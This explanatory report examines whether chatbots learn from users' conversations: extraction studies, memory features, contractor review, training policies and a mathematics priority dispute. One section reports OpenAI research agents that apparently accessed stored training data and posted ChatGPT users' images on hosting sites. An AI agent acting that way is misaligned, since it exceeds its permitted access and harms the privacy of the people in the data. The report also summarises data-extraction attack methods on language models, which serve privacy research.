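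News articles are a poor stand-in for private chats because copies of them often appear across the web. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) comes closer, since it tests bots that were fine-tuned on dialogues. Task bots are chatbots for narrow jobs, such as making bookings. The researchers tried to extract the bots' records of what customers wanted, including details such as phone numbers.

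Without giving a bot any context, the researchers reached a precision of up to 67% for single values and 26% for complete records. Precision is the share of extracted items that were in the training data. When the researchers supplied part of a record and asked for the rest, precision rose to as much as 100% for values and over 70% for complete records. However, a researcher could reach 100% precision while recovering only a small part of the data. The bots were also narrow and had specialised training, so the figures can't be applied directly to ChatGPT or Claude. The results do show that a model can store personal details from dialogues, and that someone who already knows part of a record can get more of it.

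Something similar could happen when users publish their own chats. Zhiping Zhang and colleagues worked with a collection of 50,496 ChatGPT conversations that people shared between December 2022 and March 2023 through a browser extension called ShareGPT. They note that the collection has become a popular dataset for fine-tuning other models. They closely read 200 conversations, chosen because they were likely to contain personal information, and found it in 106. They suspect that some of the extension's users didn't expect the public to see their chats. Those users' words may have helped train models they had never used, regardless of what OpenAI did with its own copy. This is a known way for private chats to enter training data, but we don't know from this whether any of the resulting models repeated a particular person's details to a stranger.

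### When the wording changes but the content doesn't

Most extraction studies test for exact or nearly exact copies. That is sensible for a phone number, but it could miss a writer's plot that a model reproduced with new names.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, compared what models produced with their post-training data, looking for matches in meaning as well as wording. They used models whose developers had published that data. They gave OLMo 2 only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. Because that marker first appears in post-training, they expected the model to continue with text like its post-training data. It did, producing both a user's question and an answer.

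In one case, OLMo 2 wrote a multiple-choice maths question that was nearly identical to a training example. The equation and the correct answer, 5184, were the same, but the four wrong answers were different. The pair scored about 0.70 on a standard measure of matching characters, well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorisation, but 0.99 on a measure based on meaning.

The character-matching measures detected almost no memorisation in 100,000 of the model's outputs. Barbero and colleagues then compared a million outputs by meaning, and estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of what can be extracted. They chose the threshold for a match by hand, after looking at examples. A match in meaning is also weaker evidence of memorisation than an exact copy, because a model that has learned what exam questions look like could write a very similar one without storing the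 original.

Their results also bear on the quality-indicator view, which holds that a model trained on scores learns only which answers were good. They recovered training prompts from a second model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had been post-trained with reinforcement learning, where scores for a model's answers guide the changes to its weights. The model had therefore retained some of the questions too. However, it was not trained on users' private chats, and recovering the prompts relies on control over the chat markers, which users of closed models like ChatGPT don't normally have.

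The looser fear, that a user's story might inspire other people's stories, is much harder to test. When The Mary Sue asked ChatGPT for a book idea, it suggested a librarian who finds an untitled book in which events from her own life appear. Stories about books that describe their readers' lives are common, and ChatGPT could have put this one together from published fiction, but someone who had once told it a similar story might still feel robbed.

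Coincidental matches are likely when enough people ask ChatGPT for book ideas. Suppose each idea it independently produces has a one in a million chance of being close enough to a particular writer's plot to upset her. In a million ideas, the chance of at least one such match is about 63%. A match is strong evidence only when it includes details that nobody would come up with by chance, such as an invented place name or an odd sequence of events.

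Ideas can still spread through training. If thousands of users discuss the same new technique with a chatbot and the company trains on their chats, the next model might be able to explain the technique without having memorised any sentence about it. Nobody could then tell whose chat the technique came from.

### How ChatGPT users' images got out in September 2026

Private material can also leak without passing through a model's weights. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, had posted images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. OpenAI said, "This is not an appropriate use of this data" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*).

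The images were in datasets that OpenAI used for training and evaluation in its research environment, according to ICTjournal's *Des agents d'OpenAI publient en ligne des images d'utilisateurs* (2026). *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the agents apparently got them by accessing this training data. So the agents copied stored files, and no model needed to memorise and reproduce an image.

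OpenAI said it had removed account details from the data and run a filter to remove names, contact details and account numbers, and that it couldn't link the images to accounts. If so, it would presumably struggle to notify the people affected. The company would not say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them. *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites three people familiar with the company's practices who said data treated this way might still contain identifying information.

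News reports differ on two points. Constantin and Oreskovic write that there were 53 images, while The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) says it was unclear whether the number referred to images or users. It also says that the users "had agreed" to let OpenAI train on their data. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, says that they had not opted out, which is more accurate because OpenAI trains on data from personal accounts unless the user turns this off. Some of these users may never have known they had a choice.

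OpenAI found the leak while reviewing records of its agents' actions. By late September it had got hosting companies to remove most of the images and was trying to remove the rest. The links were not publicly listed, but ICTjournal notes that people can still find such links.

A leak through the model's weights would be much harder to trace. No file would leave the company's servers, and the only sign might be an ordinary-looking reply in a stranger's chat. Deleting that reply wouldn't solve the problem, because the model could produce the same text again for someone else.

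People who worried about OpenAI training on their data were right that it carried a risk, even if they expected the danger to come from ChatGPT's replies. The quality-indicator view doesn't help users anticipate a leak like this, because it leaves out the stored copy of the data a company needs before it can train on anything.

### What would show that a chat had reached a stranger through the weights

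To test whether a model learns users' words, a user could start by making up a name and generating a random 12-digit number. The user would type "Orla Venn's locker code is" followed by the number into a chat that the company may use for training, and keep the number out of emails, websites and every other chatbot. A random guess would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right.

As with Lantern Thursday, someone with a different account would ask about it before and after the company releases a new model, this time with web search and memory switched off. If only the new model gave the right number, training would be by far the best explanation, though it would still be worth checking that the number hadn't leaked from the log onto a website the company used for pretraining.

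One user trying this once would probably find nothing, because the company might not select her chat for training and the model might not memorise a number that appeared only once. Researchers could plant thousands of numbers in chats, repeat some more than others, and keep a matching set that they never typed into any chatbot. If the new model gave higher probabilities to the planted numbers than to the unused ones, it would have learned something from the chats, even if it never wrote out a number in full. This test would require access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

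A test of whether a model learns users' ideas would have to be statistical. Researchers could invent 200 strange plots, describe a random 100 of them to a chatbot, and later ask its successor for a very large number of story ideas. If ten of the plots turned up and all ten were among those described, chance would be a poor explanation, since it would produce that result less than once in a thousand tries. The researchers would also need to decide in advance how closely a story had to resemble a plot to count as a match.

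Failing to extract something from a chatbot doesn't prove that its weights hold no trace of it. Rando's fine-tuned version of ChatGPT produced articles that the ordinary version usually didn't. The company can check much more easily, because it can search its training data for Orla Venn's locker code. If the code is there, the company could train a second model without that chat and see whether it still produces the code, though this would be very expensive for a large model.

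## What changes during a conversation and soon after it

When a user corrects ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the correction can change the next reply within seconds and that user's next chat within minutes or days, without changing the model's weights. A few other products, notably coding tools, retrain on users' behaviour within hours.

### How a correction works without changing the weights

Suppose a baker asks a chatbot to write a label for her Harbour Loaf, which she makes with barley flour. The chatbot lists wheat flour instead. She corrects it, and it lists barley on the next five labels.

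Engineers call this in-context learning. If x is her new request and c is the conversation before it, the correction matters because the model calculates

$$p_\theta(\text{barley} \mid c, x) \quad\text{instead of}\quad p_\theta(\text{barley} \mid x)$$

The first probability might be 0.98 and the second 0.05, although the weights θ are the same in both.

Fixed weights can respond to new facts in this way because pretraining favours it. In the pretraining text, a novel might name a character's brother in chapter one and mention him again in chapter nine, or one person on a forum might correct a figure that everyone else then uses. A model predicts such text better if it uses what came earlier, so training pushes the weights towards doing that. Most language models do this through attention. For each token, the model calculates how relevant the earlier tokens are and mixes in information from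 the relevant ones. It therefore uses the word "barley" from the baker's correction when it calculates the next label.

The original mistake also stays in the context. If the chatbot wrote "wheat" on six labels before she noticed, the context then has six examples of the wrong answer and one correction, which may be why the chatbot later writes "wheat" again. Opening a new chat and stating the flour at the start may work better than correcting it a fourth time.

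The effect ends with the chat because the next chat's input doesn't include c. It can also end sooner. Some chatbots let people edit an earlier message and continue from there, and if the baker edits her first request, the new branch no longer contains her correction. According to Google (2026), a Gemini chat uses only its last 24 hours as context if it is temporary or if the user has turned off "Keep activity", the setting that saves chats to the account, so a correction from Monday morning may have no effect on Wednesday.

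### How product memory carries a correction into the next chat

Once a memory feature has put a note about barley into a new chat's context window, the model uses it much as it used the original correction. The feature has to be selective because a person's stored information can be far too long to include in full. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* reports that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed the context window many times over, and it uses the term "context packing" for finding suitable pieces of information and condensing them to fit.

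ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the chatbot wrote these only during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that creates memories from past chats without being asked. In June 2026 it began releasing a more capable version, which also updates memories as time passes. After July, for example, it changes a note about the upcoming trip to say that the user has taken it.

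OpenAI describes "dreaming" as a process that writes and updates memories, though the name could easily suggest a model that trains itself overnight. Users can review these memories in a summary and correct them. ChatGPT looks for stored context only when it seems likely to help. OpenAI says the possible sources include old chats, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Memory can also affect a web search, for example by adding someone's diet to a query about restaurants.

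Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended, and a few organisations still have that version, which updates every 24 hours. It now saves short files on individual topics during the chat. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, and Claude takes the new date into account in the next conversation. Claude can save such details unprompted, or the user can tell it to remember something.

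By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. Someone who mentions a gluten allergy may have to mention it again next week, and could reasonably conclude that Claude has no memory. Users can allow sensitive topics in the settings, but Claude still won't save certain details, including government ID numbers and immigration status. Paid plans have a separate feature that searches old chats. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, these searches appear in the conversation, with links to the chats Claude found.

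Gemini's Memory feature uses the chats saved in a person's account to generate what Google calls personalised insights. People can also ask Gemini to save instructions, which it keeps until they delete them. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) reports that Google began extending the use of past chats to free accounts worldwide in February. Unlike Claude's default setting, Gemini's Memory may use sensitive information from earlier chats.

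Until recently, users had no easy way to see what Gemini had gathered about them. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a new page that sorts these details into categories such as work and relationships, lets users edit them, and keeps a history of changes. According to Google's support page, the feature is available only to adult subscribers in the US who use Gemini in English. But Keverenge opened it in a browser with a free account outside the US, though it was missing from the mobile app.

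The three companies' controls look similar but can have different effects:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where users can see what it remembers | A summary that may leave things out, and a list of saved memories on some accounts | A list of all saved topics | A memory summary, for eligible users |
| What happens to memory if they delete an old chat | A separate saved memory can remain | Topics saved from the chat remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise replies |
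| How to have one chat without memory | Choose an unpersonalised temporary chat | Turn memory off before the first message | Turn off "Personal Intelligence" for that chat, where available |
| Whether that chat can affect later ones | No, unless the user saves it | Not through memory, but Claude can find it in a search | Yes |

The last row could surprise people. Google warns that turning off Personal Intelligence for a chat doesn't stop Gemini from saving the chat and using it to personalise another one. To prevent that, the user needs a temporary chat.

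Turning memory off for a whole account doesn't always erase it either. Claude users can pause memory, which keeps the existing topics for later, or reset it, which deletes them permanently. When memory resumes, Claude won't add conversations that took place during the pause. ChatGPT may, because old chats remain in the user's history and can supply new memories once memory is back on. OpenAI also says it may use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even with memory off.

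### Whether saved memories can be used for training

OpenAI can train its models on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts, as *Your Year with ChatGPT* confirms, unless the user has turned off "Improve the model for everyone". By default, it doesn't train on content from business and education accounts.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company collects the instructions people save, along with the chat summaries and personalised insights that Gemini generates, and uses this data to maintain and improve its services, including the generative models behind them. The notice covers a broad category of data, so it doesn't establish that Google has trained a model on any particular person's insights.

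Google says it doesn't train directly on the photo library or Gmail inbox a user connects to Gemini, but does train on things like the prompt and the reply, after steps to filter or obscure personal data. In Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, an employee asks for the number plate of a family minivan, and Gemini finds it in a photo. The reply contains the plate number, so whether the number stays out of the training data depends on those steps.

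Anthropic's memory documentation doesn't settle whether the company trains on what Claude has saved. It explains how people can view, export and delete these memories, but has no separate rule on training. Even if Anthropic never trained on the topic files themselves, a remembered detail could enter training data if Claude repeated it in a chat that the user had allowed Anthropic to train on.

Turning training off doesn't turn memory off, so ChatGPT can still recall the barley flour tomorrow.

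### A test that anyone can run

The baker can find out where her correction went by asking the same question in four places. The question should be about something private but harmless, because Claude's default settings would exclude a health detail. She should also turn off web search if she can. A question with a short answer works well, such as "Is the flour in my Harbour Loaf wheat, rye, barley or spelt?"

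Before correcting anything, she should ask this in ten separate chats with memory off, to see how often the chatbot guesses right. Say it answers "barley" twice. She then opens an ordinary chat with memory on, asks again and tells it the right answer. Finally, she repeats the question ten times in each of these places, using the same model throughout:

| Where she asks again | What to expect | What "barley" nearly every time would show |
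|---|---|---|
| The same chat | Nearly always "barley" | The correction is still in the context window |
| New chats, memory on | Usually "barley" | The service saved the correction or found the old chat |
| New chats, memory off | About two in ten, as before | Some other store in her account is still in use, such as custom instructions or a connected app |
| A friend's account | About two in ten, as before | The answer is public, or something shared between users has changed |

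A single reply proves little, because a chatbot's answers vary and the friend could easily get "barley" by luck. Ten tries before the correction and ten after it make luck easier to rule out. Suppose the chatbot answers correctly twice before the correction and nine times after. If nothing had changed, the later chats would come out at least that far ahead only about 3 times in 1,000. Two correct answers before and three after would not be evidence of a change, since chance alone would put at least three of those five in the later chats half the time.

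Repeating the question can still mislead the baker. If the service never saved the correction, it will be missing from all ten new chats, and the baker may wrongly decide that the product has no memory. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports OpenAI's own figures, which show factual recall rising from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. At the newer rate, ChatGPT would still miss about one fact in six.

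So she should correct it about several unrelated things. If ChatGPT recalled each fact independently 82.8% of the time, it would miss all of three facts with probability

$$(1-0.828)^3 \approx 0.005$$

or about once in 200 tests. OpenAI's evaluation questions may be easier or harder than hers, so this is only a rough guide. If she still gets nothing, she can explicitly ask the chatbot to remember a fact. Success would then suggest that the service hadn't saved the earlier ones on its own.

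Her questions can also contaminate the results, because each time she asks about the loaf in a normal chat, the service may save something from that chat, including a wrong answer. In ChatGPT, she can avoid this by running all ten "memory on" trials in temporary chats, which can use existing memories without creating or updating any. For the trials with memory off, she can use unpersonalised temporary chats.

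Anthropic says Claude can use a new detail in the next conversation, but some of ChatGPT's memories come from a background process, so it makes sense to repeat the test the next day.

Asking the chatbot how it knew is less useful. 9to5Google notes that people can ask Gemini whether it used information from past chats, but the answer is also generated text and could be wrong. The links to old chats that ChatGPT and Claude may show are better evidence, though OpenAI warns that its list of sources can be incomplete.

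If the chatbot answered "barley" nine times out of ten on the friend's account that same afternoon, the baker would first need to check that the recipe isn't on her bakery's website. If it isn't, and the result holds for several other invented facts, she would have serious evidence that one person's corrections were reaching everyone. The expected result is no change in the answers on the friend's account, which would rule out fast learning but not ordinary retraining later.

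### Products that do retrain within hours

People who think AI products learn quickly from their users are right about some coding tools. Cursor's Composer model, for example, can get new weights as often as every five hours. They are also right about Cursor's Tab, which suggests code while a programmer types. The programmer presses a key to accept a suggestion or carries on typing to reject it, so Cursor gets feedback on nearly every suggestion.

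Cursor explained in September 2025 how such judgements can train a model. Suppose the company wants Tab to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. It can assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when p is above 0.25. A model trained to earn more reward therefore learns when to make a suggestion as well as what to suggest. The method requires reactions to the latest version, so Cursor released new versions often. At the time, releasing one and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

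Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply almost no change in the number of accepted suggestions, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If programmers had the same number of opportunities to see a suggestion, the improvement was mostly that Tab interrupted them less with code they didn't want. That is useful, but very different from a programmer telling Tab a fact and Tab using it later.

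By late 2026, no general chatbot was publicly known to update its weights continually from its users' conversations. Lin lists persistent online learning among the things current models lack.

One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which an update erases some of what the model already knows. Developers can mix older material into each update to prevent this, but that makes the update bigger and slower, and they have to guess which skills need protecting.

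Safety testing takes time too. Lin points out that further training can change a model's style, the range of topics it covers and which requests it refuses, and recommends checking for such changes. A chatbot that got new weights every two hours would need those checks 12 times a day. If each round took a full day, the company would have to release versions it hadn't finished testing or let untested versions accumulate.

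Users could also manipulate a chatbot that learned this quickly. Tab's training pools reactions from many programmers, most of whom want code that works. A general chatbot also answers questions about small companies, local politicians and obscure illnesses. Some of these subjects may draw only a handful of honest users in a day, and fifty coordinated accounts could outnumber them.

Fast updates would also shorten the time between someone typing a secret and the model possibly repeating it to a stranger. A company could avoid this by giving each user a small private set of weight changes, so that the baker's corrections affected only her own chats. She can open a saved note, see that it says "wheat" and fix it in seconds, but she would have no comparable way to find and correct that mistake in the weights.

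## Which conversations are used for training, and how long it takes

When Bruno's owner asks ChatGPT why he has stopped eating his dry food, OpenAI stores the chat almost at once. If that chat ever affects a stranger's replies through the weights, it will probably do so weeks or months later. OpenAI publishes rules about which chats it may train on, but says little about which ones it picks or when it uses them. Outsiders therefore have to infer part of the path:

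| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stores the chat | OpenAI's help pages |
| It leaves out business accounts and people who have opted out | OpenAI's help pages |
| It removes identifying details | OpenAI's own statements, which admit that some get through |
| It filters out duplicates and unsuitable text | Partly documented for pretraining data, inferred for chats |
| It picks a sample | Inferred from the number of chats |
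| People review some chats | Leaked instructions, and OpenAI's response to them |
| The chat goes into a training set | OpenAI confirms that this happens, but not in what form |
| OpenAI trains, tests and releases a model | OpenAI documents the stages, but no timetable |

### From the log to a training set

Whether a conversation can be used for training depends first on the type of account. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out. This default covers the paid Plus and Pro plans but not business and education accounts or the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. If Bruno's owner asks her question on her personal account and again on her employer's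 Enterprise account, only the first chat is eligible for training by default.

Opting out applies to new conversations and doesn't necessarily withdraw earlier ones. OpenAI also says it may train on a whole conversation if a user who has opted out rates an answer in it.

Outsiders can see little of the next few steps. OpenAI lists preparing training data as a stage in developing its models, but that stage covers everything from web pages to chats. Jennifer King, who studies privacy policy at Stanford University, said in an interview reported in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders don't know what data the companies remove or how they try to clean it. Willison's guess that companies avoid low-quality text is plausible, since many chats are near-copies of the same homework question and others contain pasted articles, abuse, or nothing more than "thanks".

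There are also too many chats for people to read them all, so any human review has to be selective. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. If each had only one chat a week, there would be about 129 million chats a day. A team of 500 reviewers who each read 100 chats a day would see 50,000 of them, or about one in 2,600. The real numbers could be quite different, but no plausible team could read more than a small fraction. Software can process far more, and OpenAI's policy doesn't limit training to chats that a person has read.

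If a chat gets through, OpenAI could train on the conversation as it stands, pair the question about Bruno with a better answer, or have someone rate several possible answers to it. OpenAI doesn't publish how often it does each of these, though the choice affects what the model learns.

When developers train on example answers, for instance, they often count only the errors the model makes on the answer. If u is the user's message and a₁ to aₘ are the tokens of the answer, the error is

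$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(a_t \mid u,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

The user's message is only input in this training, so the model isn't directly pushed to write "He has stopped eating his dry food". It is pushed to write the answer, including the dog's name if the answer begins "Poor Bruno!". Training on the whole conversation would also push the model to write the user's own words.

### What contractors see

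*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) is the most detailed account so far of how people review ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes with the entire conversation. Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and several of the prompts.

A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt and summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises a set of ChatGPT's answers. One guide describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less inclined to flatter people and agree with them, and to stop presenting itself as human-like.

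These contractors mainly teach ChatGPT how to answer. Their work partly confirms what some people interviewed in 2023 thought, that the system used their messages to judge quality. It especially supports the woman who imagined human reviewers labelling answers as good or bad. But the contractor's judgement counts here, not the user's, so Bruno's owner could be delighted with her answer and never learn that a contractor had given it a low mark. The contractor also has to read what she wrote to grade the answer.

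The dashboard doesn't show usernames, but it sometimes shows a "user memories summary" above the prompt, which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and may include where in the world they live. Contractors can therefore see information from product memory, which otherwise affects only its owner's chats. Someone might leave her home town out of a question about an illness, but the contractor could still see roughly where she lives because she once asked about local schools.

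OpenAI told Cox that before contractors see conversations, it runs them through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references. A message such as "I'm the vet who lost the election for mayor" contains no name, number or address, but someone from the same town could identify the writer. If contractors read 50,000 chats a day, each with one identifying detail, a filter that caught 99% of those details would still miss 500 a day.

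Cox didn't quote any of the prompts, to protect sources, so readers can't judge how often sensitive details appear. But the main points also rest on company statements. OpenAI described the filtering it does before reviewers see a chat and acknowledged that it can fail, and Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. Reviewing chats to improve models is separate from the safety reviews that OpenAI had already announced, in which staff look at chats that suggest a user plans to hurt someone.

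Some users clearly didn't expect a person to read their chats, since they asked ChatGPT to keep what they had written to itself. OpenAI didn't answer when Cox asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but it pointed to a help page after the story came out, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). Google tells users more plainly, in a line in Gemini, that humans review some saved chats.

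Constantin argues that European law already required OpenAI to tell people. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that an organisation's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them. On this reading, the duty applies even if usernames are removed. The case wasn't about chatbots, though, so a court would still have to decide what the ruling requires of OpenAI, including whether a help page is enough.

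### What the companies' policies allow

OpenAI's default is common. King led a study of six American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Her team read 28 documents, including privacy policies, the policies they linked to, and guidance that users could reach from the chatbots. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that the researchers took their method from California's consumer privacy law, which all six companies have to follow. They checked whether each company trains on users' input, what personal data it collects for this, and what choice it gives people.

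All six companies trained on chats by default, and only some let users opt out. Some kept the data indefinitely, some let human reviewers read transcripts for training, and only some said they removed identifying information first. Uploaded files could also be used, which people may not realize if they think training only involves messages. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also routinely combined chats with information from their other products, such as searches and purchases.

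The companies differed in how they handled children's data. Google had said it would train on teenagers' data if they opted in, while Microsoft said it collected data from under-18s but didn't build language models with it. Anthropic didn't allow under-18s to have accounts, but didn't require proof of age.

King's study establishes what the companies reserved the right to do. It can't show what happened to any particular chat, because a company whose policy permits training on every conversation might use only one in a thousand. King also gives a hypothetical example of someone who asks a chatbot for heart-friendly recipes and later sees advertisements for medication. In this example, the company builds a profile of the user, which it could do without changing the chatbot's weights.

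For the three chatbots that come up most often in research on folk theories, the position looks like this:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company train on personal chats by default? | Yes (March 2026) | Yes (October 2025) | Yes (October 2025) |
| Do people review chats? | Yes, including contractors (September 2026) | Yes, if the user has the training setting on (September 2026) | Yes, some saved chats (September 2026) |
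| How long does the company keep chats? | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | The same, but up to five years for de-identified copies in training | It depends on the account's activity settings |
| Where can users refuse training? | "Improve the model for everyone", under Data Controls | The account's training setting | The "Keep activity" setting |

Stanford HAI doesn't give separate retention periods for Meta and Microsoft, and the study didn't cover xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

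In autumn 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it would train on people's conversations with Claude unless they opted out. Stanford HAI calls this a "quiet change", although Anthropic had announced it in August and used a notice to ask existing users to choose. The switch in that notice was already set to allow training, which may be why Stanford HAI describes training as the default, while Constantin refers to users who "switch the setting on".

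Someone who learned in 2024 that Anthropic didn't generally train on Claude chats would have been right to believe it for a year. By the end of 2025, it was no longer true for users who had accepted the new setting, though Claude would have seemed the same to talk to.

### How long it takes

None of these policies specifies when a user's chat might affect a model. The delay consists of the wait until the company next collects chats and the time it takes to prepare them, train the model, and test it before release.

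Suppose a company collects chats on the last day of each month, spends two weeks preparing them, trains for three weeks and tests for four. A chat from 2 March would wait 29 days for collection and another 63 for the new model, which would come out on 2 June, 92 days after the chat. A chat from 30 March would be in the same model after only 64 days, while one from 1 April would miss it. Any company that works in batches will have this kind of variation, so even if it published its schedule, it couldn't give users a single figure for how long a chat takes to reach a new model.

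The delay also depends on what kind of training uses the chat. OpenAI's "further training" may mean post-training, which can start from an existing model. A company that saved chats for its next pretraining run would usually take longer, because it would then have to post-train and test the new model.

An AI company's employees can use a new model long before the public can. In September 2026, OpenAI began using a model for mathematics within days of starting to train it, then replaced it with a further-trained version during the project. A chat could therefore influence a model available only to employees months before anyone could detect that chat's influence in ChatGPT.

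### What companies disclose about particular models

Transparency rules might fill some of these gaps. The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of each general-purpose model's training content, following a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline".

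Companies were slow to follow the EU requirement. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, days after the rules took effect, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Both companies described their training data only briefly in model cards, the short documents that accompany a new model, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. The EU began enforcing the requirement on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) are dated in the last three days of July.

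AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* evaluates 80 of these summaries and finds that some are hard to access and many answers are vague or incomplete.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier model, and OpenAI says the same of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. If a message about Bruno had slightly shifted GPT-5.5's weights, GPT-6 Astra would not have inherited that shift directly. For the message to affect the new model, OpenAI would have had to use the chat again or train the model on text that GPT-5.5 had written. Reusing a dataset is easy, so a chat from 2025 could still help to train several models in a row.

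The summary for GPT-6 Astra also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so later versions may not get a new description of their data. OpenAI's statement under California's disclosure law lists users among the company's data sources but is just as general. Documents like these describe types and quantities of data, so no one can use them to find out whether a company trained on a particular conversation.

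### Could a mathematician's drafts have reached OpenAI's model?

A dispute in September 2026 over a famous mathematics problem depended on which conversations are used for training and how long that takes. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were approaching the problem by adding a smooth outside force to the fluid, a strategy they got from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They put their unpublished drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, throughout the project.

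On 8 September, OpenAI published its own solution, which also uses a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had started after hearing about his and Alpöge's work. He wrote that hearing OpenAI's proof used forcing "was a bright red flag", because almost nobody else he knew of was trying that approach. He also asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions, and said he got no answer. He said, "I do not know whether our data was used."

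The following dates come from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* and Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge prove a blowup with smooth forcing for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity |
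| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium Prize problems have been solved, and sets the model to work on the open ones |
| 5 September | The agents find the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Buckmaster talks to OpenAI employees |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes, and says it can't rule out that data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models |
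| 9 September | OpenAI says that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months can't have influenced the system |

There are three ways that the mathematicians' work could have helped OpenAI, and only one of them involves training.

People could have passed on what they had heard. OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, though it says it realised only later that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. The rumour's detail matters because a team that heard "someone has solved Navier–Stokes" would learn that the problem is worth trying, but one that heard "someone is getting there with a smooth force" would learn where to look. OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow an outside force, so it would have tried forcing without any hint. Its agents could also have come across Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's ideas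 in the stored copy of the internet they had access to.

Employees or agents could have looked at the Codex sessions. Joseph Perla, who runs the software company TrustedRouter, told Axios that AI labs "read your chats and copy ideas" every day. Smithsonian magazine repeats his remark without any evidence for it. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The Next Web reports that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, also denied that people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem.

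Finally, the drafts could have changed the model's weights. For the August breakthrough, the timing would have been very tight, since training started on 28 August, only 13 days after the result on 15 August. OpenAI could have added data later, because training continued while the agents worked and the agents switched to a newer version partway through. Cursor updates its coding model within days, but nothing public suggests that OpenAI trains its largest models on Codex drafts that quickly.

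OpenAI's two statements on training can both be true, although they seem to conflict. In the first, OpenAI set no time limit and said an influence was unlikely but not impossible. The second was categorical but covered only Buckmaster's prompts since about 9 July. That period includes everything Buckmaster typed about the August breakthrough, but not drafts from the spring, which couldn't have contained that result, though they might have shown which approach the pair was taking.

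Users might also be able to infer something about their own chats from the second statement, depending on why OpenAI was so certain. If OpenAI had stopped collecting chats for this model by early July, then a chat took at least two months to get from the log into its strongest model. But Buckmaster may have opted out, or had a type of account that OpenAI doesn't train on by default, in which case the statement isn't evidence of how long training takes. Live Science notes that it was unclear whether he was using Codex as an individual or under a business agreement.

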